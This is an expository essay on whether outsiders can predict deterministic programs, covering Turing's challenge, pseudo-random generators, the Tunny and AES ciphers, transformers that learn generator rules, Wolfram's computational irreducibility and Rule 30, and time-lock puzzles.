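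4. The only multiplier below 101 that turns 67 into −38, apart from a multiple of 101, is 13. Since 13 × 5 is 65 and the next number was 72, c is 7.

The observer can now predict that the next number is 27. With other constants, the common divisor may be a multiple of m, and the observer needs more outputs to find m itself. In *Inferring sequences produced by pseudo-random number generators*, Boyar (1989) proved that an efficient method can predict any linear congruential generator even when all three constants are unknown. She extended the method to many generators that produce each number by adding unknown multiples of known functions of the earlier numbers. In another paper that year, she studied generators that hide the last few binary digits of each number. The number of hidden digits her method allows grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of m, which is about six for a sixteen-figure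 modulus.

### Complicated instructions

In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth describes his attempt in 1959 to make a "super-random" number generator by making its instructions more complicated. He wanted the program's listing to baffle even someone who could read it. His Algorithm K turns one ten-digit number into another. The first digit determines the number of rounds of scrambling, from one to ten, and the second determines where in the list of steps each round begins. The steps include swapping the two halves of the number, multiplying it by 1,001,001,001, and reducing every nonzero digit by one.

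When Knuth first ran the algorithm, the sequence almost immediately reached 6065038420, which the algorithm turns into itself, so every later number was the same. From another starting value, the sequence began to repeat after 7,401 numbers. A rule picked at random from all rules that turn ten-digit numbers into ten-digit numbers would on average produce about 125,000 numbers before repeating. Knuth concluded that "random numbers should not be generated with a method chosen at random".

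Turing's observer would see this collapse only by using each reply as the next question. But an observer who chooses the inputs could exploit another weakness of Algorithm K. A number that begins with 09 gets a single round, which starts at the last scrambling step. The program multiplies the number by the number one below it and keeps ten digits from the middle of the product. The replies to 0900000000, 0900000001 and 0900000002 are 9999991000, 0000009000 and 0000027000. Each is 18,000 more than the last, ignoring the carry into an eleventh digit. Only one input in a hundred begins with 09, but Algorithm K still fails the exam that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali devised, because the observer may choose which untried input to be tested on.

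One step of Algorithm K came from the middle-square method, which John von Neumann suggested in about 1946. This method squares the last number and takes the middle digits of the result as the next number. According to Knuth, G. E. Forsythe tried sixteen four-digit starting values, and twelve of them ended in the cycle 6100, 2100, 4100, 8100. With numbers of 38 binary digits, Nicholas Metropolis got a sequence of about 750,000 numbers before it degenerated, and it passed statistical tests for randomness. Yet anyone who knew the method could have predicted each number from the one before. These tests check for particular patterns, such as some digits appearing too often, and a sequence can pass them all while following a rule that is easy to guess.

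### Questioning the ten-wheel Tunny

The ten-wheel version of the German Tunny machine is a more serious candidate, because its designers were trying to defeat expert codebreakers. Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that Turing's program may have simulated it, but they do not test it against an observer who sees both the inputs and the replies. The calculation below, which is not theirs, assumes that the program takes five binary digits at a time and that every wheel advances one pin after each input.

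The observer can get the key by adding the input to the reply without carrying. It is easier to enter 00000 every time, because the replies are then the key.

Each of the five digits of the key is the sum of the readings from just two wheels. As an example with much smaller wheels, suppose a wheel with two pins repeats the digits 1, 0 and a wheel with three pins repeats 1, 1, 0. Their sum repeats every six digits, as 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

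1. The two-pin wheel gives the same reading every two steps, so adding two key digits that are two places apart cancels its contribution.
2. What is left depends only on the three-pin wheel, so it is the same three steps later.
3. The first digit plus the third therefore equals the fourth plus the sixth. This means that the sixth digit is the sum of the first, third and fourth, which is 0 + 1 + 1, or 0.

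The same reasoning works for wheels with 41 and 43 pins, which together supply one digit of the key. From the 85th step on, that digit is the sum of its values 41, 43 and 84 steps earlier. The other four pairs have 78, 80, 79 and 82 pins in total, so their digits become predictable slightly sooner. An observer who knew the wheel lengths could therefore predict every reply after 84 questions, which would take less than three minutes at two seconds each.

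An observer who doesn't know the lengths can use the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which dates from the late 1960s and finds the shortest linear recurrence that fits a sequence. A linear recurrence is a rule, like the one above, that gets each digit by adding certain earlier ones, and its order is how many places back it reaches. The order here is at most 83, not 84. Any 41 consecutive digits include every pin of the 41-pin wheel once, so that wheel adds the same amount to their total wherever they start. Two such totals that start 43 places apart are therefore equal. Together they span 84 digits, so the first 83 determine the last.

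The algorithm needs twice as many digits as the order of the recurrence, so the observer needs about 166 consecutive replies, which take five and a half minutes. The observer can then predict later replies correctly without learning how the pins are set.

Adding more wheels would not have made the machine much harder to predict. As long as every wheel moves regularly and the machine only adds the readings, the order of the recurrence cannot exceed the total number of pins. Even if pins filled all 40,000 binary digits of the larger estimate of the program's size, 80,000 replies would be enough to predict the rest, and the observer could collect them in about 44 hours.

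The memoryless design, in which each number sets the starting positions of the wheels and the reply is the key, is no harder to predict. An observer who knows how the number sets the positions can keep the second group of wheels still and move the first group through its positions in 41 questions, since its longest wheel has 41 pins. Moving the second group through its remaining positions takes another 58. The observer can then work out the reply for any combination of positions by adding three of these 99 replies.

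These results are compatible with Good and Michie's high opinion of the ten-wheel machine. Copeland and Proudfoot report that Michie considered it "overwhelmingly probable" that the British would never have broken the machine, but he was judging what codebreakers could do in wartime. They usually had only the enciphered messages, so they could not get the key by adding the input to the reply, and they had to work out the design of a machine they had never seen. From August 1944 the Germans also changed the pin settings daily.

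Methods have also improved since 1949. Mathematicians then could have solved the equations for the recurrence by ordinary algebra, but they would first have had to think of looking for a recurrence. Copeland and Proudfoot therefore say only that the machine might have gone unbroken for Turing's thousand years if its users made no security errors and codebreaking stayed much as it was in 1949.

Turing's observer sees the inputs as well as the replies, so a cipher that protects messages from eavesdroppers may still fail his challenge. The two extra wheels on the real Tunny caused irregular movement that helped the British break the cipher, but it also disrupted the simple recurrence that Turing's observer would use to predict the replies.

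### Ciphers that have survived

Designers now expect a cipher to withstand an opponent who knows how it works and can choose the inputs. The most widely used cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the United States government adopted in 2001. One version, AES-128, uses a secret key of 128 binary digits to turn one number of that length into another. With a fixed key, it is a memoryless program whose inputs and outputs are numbers of up to 39 decimal digits.

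AES-128 treats the input as sixteen groups of eight digits and works on them in ten rounds. In each round it replaces each group using a fixed table, moves the groups around, and adds digits derived from the key. In every round except the last, it also mixes the groups four at a time. The table provides most of what Shannon called confusion, and moving and mixing the groups provides what he called diffusion.

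AES-128 has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. Trying 10^18 a second would take about ten trillion years, so an attacker needs a better method. Cryptographers have searched for one in public since the late 1990s, often by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at the company used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes the attack as covering seven of the ten rounds and being 200 to 800 times better than the best earlier ones. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* notes that it still requires an impractical number of chosen inputs.

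In an August 2026 preprint, *Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128*, Sule and Telangi report that they can recover up to 80 unknown digits of the key in a practical time if they already know the other 48. They extrapolate from tests with 64, 72 and 80 unknown digits to all 128, and propose a search that they say "has a chance of success". Recovering 80 digits would be remarkable if other cryptographers confirmed it. But breaking the cipher would require them to recover a complete key, and the step to 128 digits is a prediction about how their method will behave.

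The record of AES is good evidence that its replies are hard to predict with the methods published so far. The design is public, many capable people have tried, and success would make them famous. This evidence is much stronger than one programmer's confidence in a program that nobody else has examined, but it can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of or that somebody has kept secret.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme that is a candidate for a new American standard, illustrates the risk. Human experts had reviewed it for more than two years when the same Anthropic model found an improved attack in 60 hours, The Decoder reports. The attack used a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that the reviewers had missed. A similar surprise is less likely with AES, which has been reviewed for more than ten times as long, but no amount of review can rule it out.

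The record of AES is also weak evidence in favour of Turing's program. AES-128 looks up 160 replacements for every reply and must do the mixing as well. The Manchester pilot machine had time for only about 1,100 instructions in two seconds, so it almost certainly could not have run AES in that time. Stored as a list, the replacement table alone takes up 2,048 binary digits, twice the smaller estimate of the size of Turing's whole program.

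### Neural networks that learn the rule

Boyar's observer knows what kind of rule the generator follows and only has to find its constants. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, tested whether a neural network could learn the kind of rule from examples. They used transformers, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it and are the type of network behind current language models.

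The researchers trained the networks on sequences from linear congruential generators with many different constants. They then gave each network the start of a sequence whose multiplier and added constant were not in its training data, and had it continue the sequence. The network received no further training, so its only information about the new constants came from the numbers it was given.

For a modulus of 2,048, a very small network with a single layer was enough. It first learned to copy sequences that repeated within its input, then later, quite suddenly, learned to predict sequences that took longer to repeat. For moduli from 2^16 to 2^32, Tao and colleagues used networks with two layers and trained each on about a million sequences of 512 numbers. Training for the largest modulus took nearly 22 hours on four graphics processors.

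The best networks reached 100% accuracy on the unseen constants once they were given enough numbers. The quantity they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus sixteen times larger required about twice as many. But with a modulus of 2^32, the largest tested, only one of five networks reached 100% and stayed there.

### Copying the last digits

Tao and colleagues also worked out how the networks made their predictions. The method depends on a weakness of generators whose modulus is a power of two. The last binary digit of their numbers repeats every two steps, the last two digits repeat every four, the last three every eight, and so on.

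For example, a generator that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder on division by 16 produces, starting from 1, the numbers 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and 14, followed by 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7 and 6. In binary, the first and ninth numbers are 0001 and 1001, which have the same last three digits. So do the second and tenth, 1000 and 0000. Someone who has seen eight numbers can copy the last three binary digits of the next one from the number eight places back, and has only the first digit to work out.

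The network did much the same. When it had seen at least 2^k numbers, it looked back 2^k places and copied the last k digits, and it used numbers at other distances to work out the rest. Its accuracy therefore rose in steps, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on. When the researchers let it use only the earlier number to which it gave most weight, it could still copy the last digits but not work out the others. This is good evidence that the network used the method and that the method explains the steps in its accuracy.

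In a harder test, the modulus was also new to the network. The network needed at least three layers for this, and Tao and colleagues succeeded only with moduli up to 2^16. One part of the network estimated the modulus from the largest numbers seen so far, a reasonable method because every number must be smaller than the modulus. The researchers then took a sequence whose modulus was 2,048 and replaced that part's output with its output for a sequence whose modulus was 1,024. The network often went on to predict numbers below 1,024.

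Ordinary algebra needs far fewer outputs than these networks, as the example with five numbers shows. The networks' advantage is that they don't have to be given the kind of rule in advance, but they could learn about it from their training, which included up to four million sequences made by rules of the same kind.

Other researchers have applied neural networks to the Mersenne Twister, a generator that stores 624 numbers of 32 binary digits each, or 19,968 digits in all. This is about half the larger estimate for Turing's program. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation (2025)* considers using transformers both to run such generators and to test whether their output is predictable. According to *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis (2026)*, an observer without the seed needs 624 outputs to predict the next. Collecting them would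 take about 21 minutes at two seconds each. Each new internal number depends on only three of the earlier 624. The weights of one trained network reflected this dependence, but the network was no faster than doing the algebra directly.

### When the output hides the state

Linear congruential generators are easy to predict partly because each output is the complete internal state. Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the widely used NumPy software, update their state by the same rule but scramble it before output. A typical version combines the two halves of the state, keeps half the digits, and rotates them by an amount that depends on the first few digits of the state. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers to predict such generators.

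When the generators had 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs, networks trained on one type of generator could predict the outputs of generators with unseen constants almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. A network trained on several types together also had to identify the type, and needed 512 outputs to pass 90% accuracy. For a simpler generator that revealed only the first bit of its state, a network still reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output, compared with 50% for guessing.

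The table compares these experiments with those on the simpler generators.

| | Tao and colleagues, known modulus | Tao and colleagues, new modulus | Tao and Barkeshli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest modulus m | 2^32 | 2^16 | 2^22 |
| Network | 2 layers | 6 layers, about 76 million parameters | 4 layers, 52 million parameters |
| Training sequences | 1 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Accuracy required | 100% | 60% | 90% |
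| Growth in outputs needed | about m^0.25 | m^0.24 to m^0.33 | half the square root of m |

Scrambling the output makes the number of outputs needed grow much faster, reaching 1,024 for a modulus of 2^22. Training also became harder. Networks trained from scratch on a modulus of 2^20 predicted the 640th number with only 4% accuracy by the end of training. They did well only if the researchers started with a network already trained on a smaller modulus, preferably while mixing in a few of the easier sequences.

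If the same pattern held up to the modulus of NumPy's generator, 2^128, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs, which would take nearly 600 billion years at two seconds each. This figure is very uncertain because the experiments covered only moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, but making the networks larger seems unlikely to be enough.

Yet in 2020 Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage published a method that breaks the full-sized generator, recovering its state from 64 outputs with up to 20,000 hours of processor time. As Tao and Barkeshli point out, the attacker must know the multiplier, the modulus and the method of scrambling. Their networks were not given any of these, but were trained on millions of sequences from similar generators. Turing's observer has only one machine to study, but could guess what kind of program Turing had used, write similar ones and train a network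 on their output.

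## Computational irreducibility and the evidence for it

The observers in those experiments had to discover an unknown rule. Someone who already knows the rule can always get the answer by running it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who later founded the company behind the Mathematica software, argued that often there is no quicker way.

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) treated physical processes as computations. One can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating every step. Physicists can often use far fewer steps, since a formula can give the position of a planet orbiting a star in a million years as easily as its position tomorrow. But the computer that evaluates the formula is also a physical system, and Wolfram argued that it has no general advantage over a system capable of the same computations. He called a system computationally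 irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than the system itself takes.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram described irreducibility as "a very general phenomenon". His best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change in steps by the same fixed rule, which depends only on nearby cells.

### Four steps of Rule 30

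The simplest cellular automata have a single row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, there are eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. This is Rule 30:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
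| Cell's next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the second line, which is 30 in binary. Suppose the starting row, row 0, has one black cell and is white everywhere else.

1. Only three cells have a combination other than 000. Their combinations are 001, 010 and 100, which all give black, so row 1 is 111.
2. The combinations are now 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, so row 2 is 11001.
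3. The combinations are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, so row 3 is 1101111.
4. The combinations are 001, 011, 110, 101, 011, 111, 111, 110 and 100, so row 4 is 110010001.

The centre cell has so far been 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. As the process continues, regular stripes appear on the left, but the centre column looks random and nobody has found a formula for it. Finding the centre cell of row n directly means working out about n²/2 cells, which is half a trillion for the millionth row.

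### Rules with a formula

Rule 158 differs from Rule 30 only in that 111 gives black instead of white. From a single black cell, its first four new rows are 111, 11101, 1110011 and 111011101. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a formula for every row. If n is even, row n is 1110 repeated n/2 times, followed by a 1. If n is odd, it is 111 followed by (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. The centre cell is therefore white exactly when n divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 3. For example, one can tell that it is white in row 999,999 without working out the 999,998 rows before it.

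Another close relative of Rule 30 also has a formula. If p, q and r are the colours of the three cells, Rule 150 gives the remainder when p + q + r is divided by 2. Rule 30 does the same with p + q + r + qr. Wolfram (2019) remarks in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that all the complexity of Rule 30 comes from that one extra term. When Rule 150 starts from a single black cell, its centre column is always black. A cell next to the centre in row n is black if n + 1, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. Checking this for any row up to the millionth takes at most twenty digits.

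A pattern can look complicated and still have a shortcut. The powers of 3, written in base 6 one below the other, form a complicated pattern that a cellular automaton can generate. Yet someone can find the last few digits of a distant row by squaring repeatedly and keeping only those digits each time. Starting from 3, twenty squarings reach row 1,048,576. As Wolfram points out, this works because multiplication is associative, and nobody knows of anything similar for Rule 30.

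### What simulations have found

By 2019 people had computed the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column. Wolfram reports that the sequence had not become periodic and that 500,025,038 of the cells were black, 50,076 more than were white. A billion tosses of a fair coin would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Every possible block of up to 22 cells had appeared. He also found no regularity when he applied many statistical tests and tried to train a neural network to compute the sequence.

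These results support the claim that Rule 30 has no easy shortcut, but they can't rule out one that nobody has thought of. Statistical tests are especially weak evidence, because some pseudorandom generators pass them even though a fast formula gives their distant outputs.

Rule 30 does have shortcuts for cells away from the centre. The last cell of every row is black. The next-to-last is black in odd rows and white in even ones, as the four rows above show. The cell k places from the right-hand end repeats in a cycle of at most 2^k rows, because its cycle is either as long as the longest cycle to its right or twice as long. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, computed the rightmost 121 diagonals that are not entirely white, up to row 2^40, which is about a trillion. Simulating that many rows directly would take around 10^24 updates. The method does not help with the centre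 cell of row n, which is n places from the end and may have an extremely long cycle.

### Universality

The most important theorem about these simple rules is that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Cook had already proved this when he wrote *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), which describes the rule in two parts: a 0 becomes 1 if the value to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1.

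*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two parts. The first shows that some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal computer. A cyclic tag system consists of a string of binary digits and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, it deletes the first digit of its string and, if that digit was 1, adds the current string from the list to the end of what remains. It then moves to the next string in the list, returning to the top after the last. The second part arranges small patterns in Rule 110 that travel along the row and collide in ways that reproduce the system's steps.

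Because Rule 110 is universal, some questions about its unlimited future have no general method of solution. Such a method could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. But running Rule 110 for a given number of steps always gives its state at that point, and universality does not establish how long finding that state must take. The time needed also depends on the starting row. If every cell is white, for instance, the row stays white forever and is easy to predict. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from universality that finding a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step "without shortcuts".

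### P-completeness

Cook's construction seemed to need exponential time, so n steps of Rule 110 might accomplish only about log n steps of the computation it simulated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that polynomial time is enough. They concluded that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting Rule 110 for n steps is in P because the direct method takes about n² updates. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P has an easy, parallelizable translation into it.

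Some problems can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. Processors can add a million numbers in twenty rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of how many numbers there are. Simulating n steps of Rule 110 with one processor per cell takes n rounds. If some reasonable number of processors could reduce this to a power of log n, every problem in P could be solved that quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so P-completeness is strong evidence against such a speed-up rather than a proof.

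Even if someone proved the missing step, a particular starting row might still be easy, because the theorem concerns arbitrary rows. The theorem also would not exclude a smaller speed-up, such as from n rounds to the square root of n.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem proves, without any unproved assumption, that some computations have no large shortcut. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in any constant multiple of n² steps.

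The proof uses a program that takes the text of another program, runs that other program on the same text for a limited time, and gives the opposite answer if the run finishes. No program that always finishes within the limit can match all of this program's answers, because the two give different answers when the input is the text of the faster program. Zwirn and Delahaye infer that nobody can greatly speed up a universal Turing machine, because doing so would speed up every program it can run, including those the theorem shows to be slow.

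Combined with Neary and Woods's result, the theorem gives a modest limit for Rule 110. According to figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 needs roughly t² log t steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. A method that predicted T steps of Rule 110 from every suitable starting row in much less than √T steps would therefore simulate Turing machines faster than the theorem allows. So extreme shortcuts fail on some rows, but the direct method takes about T² updates, which is far more than √T.

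Neither theorem applies to Rule 30 started from a single black cell. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 is universal, and even if it is, the computation from one black cell might be easy.

### Attempts at a definition

No cellular automaton literally requires running every step. In Rule 30, a cell's state after two steps depends on five neighbouring cells, so a table of their 32 combinations is enough to advance two rows at a time. A table with about two million entries would advance ten rows at a time. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a similar result for Turing machines, the linear speed-up theorem, by which another machine can do the same work in any chosen fraction of the time, apart from roughly the time needed to read the input. A definition of irreducibility therefore has to be based on how the time grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

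How fast the number of steps grows depends on the kind of computer. Zwirn and Delahaye calculate that a Turing machine with one tape takes about n³ steps to simulate n rows, because it must keep moving back and forth between the old row and the new one. A machine with two tapes can read one row while it writes the next, so it needs only about n² steps. Reducing n³ to n² by adding a second tape would teach us little about the automaton. A later paper, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility also depends on how one represents the problem.

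The definition must also cover all values of n at once, because the fastest program for the centre cell of any one row just prints 0 or 1, although its author may have needed a long calculation to find out which.

Zwirn and Delahaye also wanted to preserve Wolfram's idea that any method has to follow the system's own path. They could not require exactly the same path, since a program that keeps a slightly altered version of each row, and corrects only the last, has not found a shortcut. Their definition works like this:

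1. Take the fastest machine that produces all the rows in order, and let T(n) be the time it needs to reach row n.
2. Another machine approximates this simulation if it produces, in order, data from which a fixed procedure can recover each row. The recovery must take a negligible fraction of T(n)/n, the average time per row.
3. The automaton is irreducible if every machine that can compute row n for all n approximates the simulation.

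They prove that no method can then be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. If a faster machine existed, someone could modify it to recover each row as it went along, adding very little time. The modified machine would then be a simulation faster than the fastest one, which is impossible.

However, the definition is too strict for complete rows of Rule 30. T(n) is about n², so the recovery must take much less than n steps, but row n has 2n + 1 cells. A program that stored every row with black and white swapped could not swap all the cells of row n back within that limit. It would not count as an approximation, and Rule 30 would be reducible merely because of a change of notation. The definition works better for the centre cell alone, because recovering one cell can be very quick.

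### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019, Wolfram offered a total of $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column under a single black cell:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing the nth cell require at least order n effort?

Wolfram's third question is about irreducibility. In his formal statement, an affirmative answer means that no machine can compute every cell in time proportional to n. This is stricter than the question in words, since a program that took 5n steps would refute the formal statement but would still use order n effort. Even if the formal statement is true, there could be a method much faster than the direct one, which takes order n² effort. Wolfram calls the choice of n somewhat arbitrary, and says he knows of no method whose effort grows as any power of n below two.

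He strongly suspects that the answer is yes, but very little is proved. He suggests trying to show, among other things, that the effort must grow at least as fast as log n, roughly the number of digits in n. For the billionth cell, that minimum would be about thirty steps, whereas the direct method takes about 5 × 10^17 updates. The first question is also relevant, because if the column became periodic, anyone who knew the period could find the value of a distant cell by dividing n by the period and looking at the remainder.

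Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, the proof uses the fact that a cell's present colour, its next colour and its right neighbour's present colour together determine its left neighbour's present colour. If two neighbouring columns eventually repeated with the same period, every column to their left would therefore have to repeat with that period from the same row on. A column far enough to the left is still white for more than a whole period after that row, so it would have to stay white for ever. But the pattern's left-hand edge is black and eventually reaches that column.

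In a preprint from September 2026, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey proves that a single column cannot become constant either. If a column became permanently black, the sideways rule would make the column to its left permanently white, so the proof only needs to rule out a permanently white column. Condrey finds every row that can keep a given cell white forever. All of them except the completely white row have black cells arbitrarily far to the left, whereas a row grown from one black cell has only finitely many black cells.

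Condrey's theorem also limits how long the centre can stay one colour, but it still allows a run that starts at row 1,000 to last 1,002 rows. The longest run in the first million cells is 22, according to a note in Wolfram's book. Condrey says that period two is the next unsolved case and that his result does not settle the first prize problem.

Another preprint from that month, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), limits one kind of shortcut. A machine with only a few states can compute the column beside the centre in Rule 150 by reading the binary digits of the row number from last to first. For Rule 30's centre column, any such machine would need at least 8,191 states, because the column contains 8,191 different subsequences made by taking cells at equal intervals, and the machine would need a separate state for each. The result does not rule out a larger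 machine of this kind or a fast program of another kind.

Researchers have made less progress on the second question. If coin tosses decide the colour of every cell in the starting row, each later cell is equally likely to be black or white. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes that nothing follows from this about the column that grows from a single black cell, and calls that column's randomness a central open question.

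*Rule 30 Resolved*, posted on the open repository Zenodo in March 2026, claims a stronger result. Its title includes the phrase "unconditional convergence", but its main result depends on stability and spectral gap conditions, according to its introduction. There is no sign that other mathematicians have accepted it, and Condrey still described the first problem as open six months later. According to the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, nobody could yet prove in October 2026 whether the column repeats.

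### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram expects irreducibility almost everywhere because of his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If so, a computer used to predict such a process has no general advantage over it. Wolfram says the principle strongly suggests that Rule 30 is universal, but that he sees no obvious way to prove it.

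The principle is a conjecture, supported by the discovery that some very simple systems are universal. These include Rule 110 and a Turing machine with two states and three colours, for which Wolfram offered a prize in 2007. Someone won the prize within a few months, and Wolfram considers the result strong further evidence. But a few examples are weak evidence for a claim about almost all processes, and "obviously simple" is vague enough to protect the principle from counterexamples. If someone found a formula for Rule 30's centre column, a defender could say that the column had been simple all along. The principle also concerns what a system can compute from suitable starting conditions, so it could be true even if there were a shortcut for computing the column that grows from a single black cell.

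The main criticism of Wolfram's thesis is that people often infer irreducibility from their failure to find a shortcut. Turing objected to the same kind of inference about laws of behaviour. Zwirn and Delahaye acknowledged in 2011 that no one had yet proved any explicit object irreducible under their definition. Their candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number, and 2^n written in decimal.

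At least one of these, computing 2^n, does not qualify, because repeated squaring skips nearly all the smaller powers. Ten squarings, starting from 2, give 2^1,024. With fast multiplication, the time to compute 2^n this way grows only slightly faster than n, while the time to produce every earlier power grows as about n². The nth prime is also a poor candidate, because mathematicians can count primes without finding each one.

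The digits of π also had a hidden shortcut. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could find the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, though the effort it takes still grows at least in proportion to n.

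## How irreducibility bears on Turing's challenge

Computational irreducibility limits people who know the rule, whereas Turing's challenge limits people who do not.

### Two seconds of work

Turing's program could execute only about 1,100 instructions per reply. A clerk with the program on paper, spending five minutes on each instruction, would work out a reply in less than four days, even if no shorter calculation gave the same result. Turing expected that someone without the program would be unable to predict its replies even after a thousand years of observation, so irreducibility alone cannot explain the challenge.

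Irreducibility probably does not apply to Turing's program. Zwirn and Delahaye define it by how the work grows as a process continues, but this program takes numbers of a fixed length and always stops within two seconds.

### Four machines

Inferring a rule and finding a shortcut for it are separate tasks, and either can be easy when the other is hard.

| | Shortcut known | No shortcut known |
|---|---|---|
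| Easy to infer | Rule 60 on a ring of cells | Rule 30 with every cell visible |
| No known way to infer | AES applied to 1, 2, 3 and so on | AES applied repeatedly to its own output |

Under Rule 60, a cell's next value is the sum, without carrying, of its own value and its left neighbour's. If a ring of five cells starts as 10011, the next two rows are 01010 and 01111. Adding to each cell the one two places to its left turns 10011 directly into 01111. Adding the cell four places to the left advances the ring four steps, and the same method works for every power of two. Since a million is the sum of seven powers of two, seven such additions replace a million steps.

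An outsider who sees only one cell of the ring can also predict that cell's later values. They obey a linear recurrence whose order is at most the number of cells, so for a ring of 127 cells the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm needs at most 254 values to find the recurrence. Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science* that designers widely used essentially this kind of recurrence to generate keys in the early years of electronic cryptography.

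Rule 30 is just as easy to infer for someone who can see every cell. Wolfram points out in *Deducing cellular automaton rules* that, for each entry of the rule, one only has to find a place in the pattern where it was used. In the pattern that grows from one black cell, rows 0 to 2 reveal seven of the eight entries. The remaining combination, 101, first occurs in row 3, and row 4 shows that it gives white. An observer who assumes that each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours therefore has the complete rule after five rows. But to find the centre cell of a distant row, that observer still has to run the rule row by row.

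Suppose a machine encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret AES key. Its owner can find the billionth output immediately by encrypting the number one billion. An outsider has no known practical way to predict even the next output. The owner of any memoryless program can skip ahead in the same way, because no reply depends on the earlier ones.

The owner loses this advantage if the machine instead produces each output by enciphering the previous one. As far as anyone knows, the owner must then perform a billion encryptions to find the billionth output. Prediction becomes neither easier nor harder for outsiders.

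The entries in the table are not equally certain. Rule 60's shortcut and recurrence are proved, but the claims about AES and Rule 30 rest on no one having found better methods. Anyone who doubts that Rule 30 is irreducible can use Rule 110 instead. The eight entries in its rule table are also easy to read from a full pattern that uses them all, and the time hierarchy theorem rules out extreme shortcuts from some starting rows. A pseudorandom function could replace AES as the example of a machine that outsiders cannot predict, but no one has proved that such functions exist either.

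### A shortcut for one person

A process can also have a shortcut that only some people can use. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a certain time had passed. They suggested uses such as sealed auction bids and diaries that stay private for fifty years. In their method, the solver has to square a number many times in succession, while the sender can calculate the result quickly.

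Here is a small example:

1. The sender picks two secret primes, 11 and 23, and publishes their product, 253.
2. The solver must start with 2 and square it a million times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by 253. The first few results are 4, 16, 3, 9 and 81.
3. A million squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1,000,000. The sender, who knows the primes, calculates (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. Powers of 2 leave the same remainders again after every 220 powers, so only the remainder of the exponent on division by 220 matters. This is 56, which the sender can find in a few dozen steps.
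4. Since 56 is 32 + 16 + 8, the sender multiplies three of the early results, 81 × 9 × 3, to get 2,187. The remainder on division by 253 is 163, which is the answer.

The sender adds this answer to the key that enciphers the message, then throws the primes away. A real puzzle needs primes hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 253, and with such small numbers the results of the squarings start repeating after about twenty steps. Rivest and colleagues say that a solver who can't factor the product seems to have no faster way to find the answer than to do all the squarings.

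The solver of a time-lock puzzle knows the complete rule and the starting number, so the only obstacle to predicting the result is the time it takes. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated people who had recently solved a puzzle of this kind that he set in the 1990s. By contrast, someone trying to work out the Manchester machine's program will never get any closer by waiting without new ideas.

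The shortcut exists even after the sender has forgotten the primes, because a program containing them would compute the millionth result in a few dozen steps. But the squarings would look as irreducible as Rule 30 to anyone who could not factor the product.

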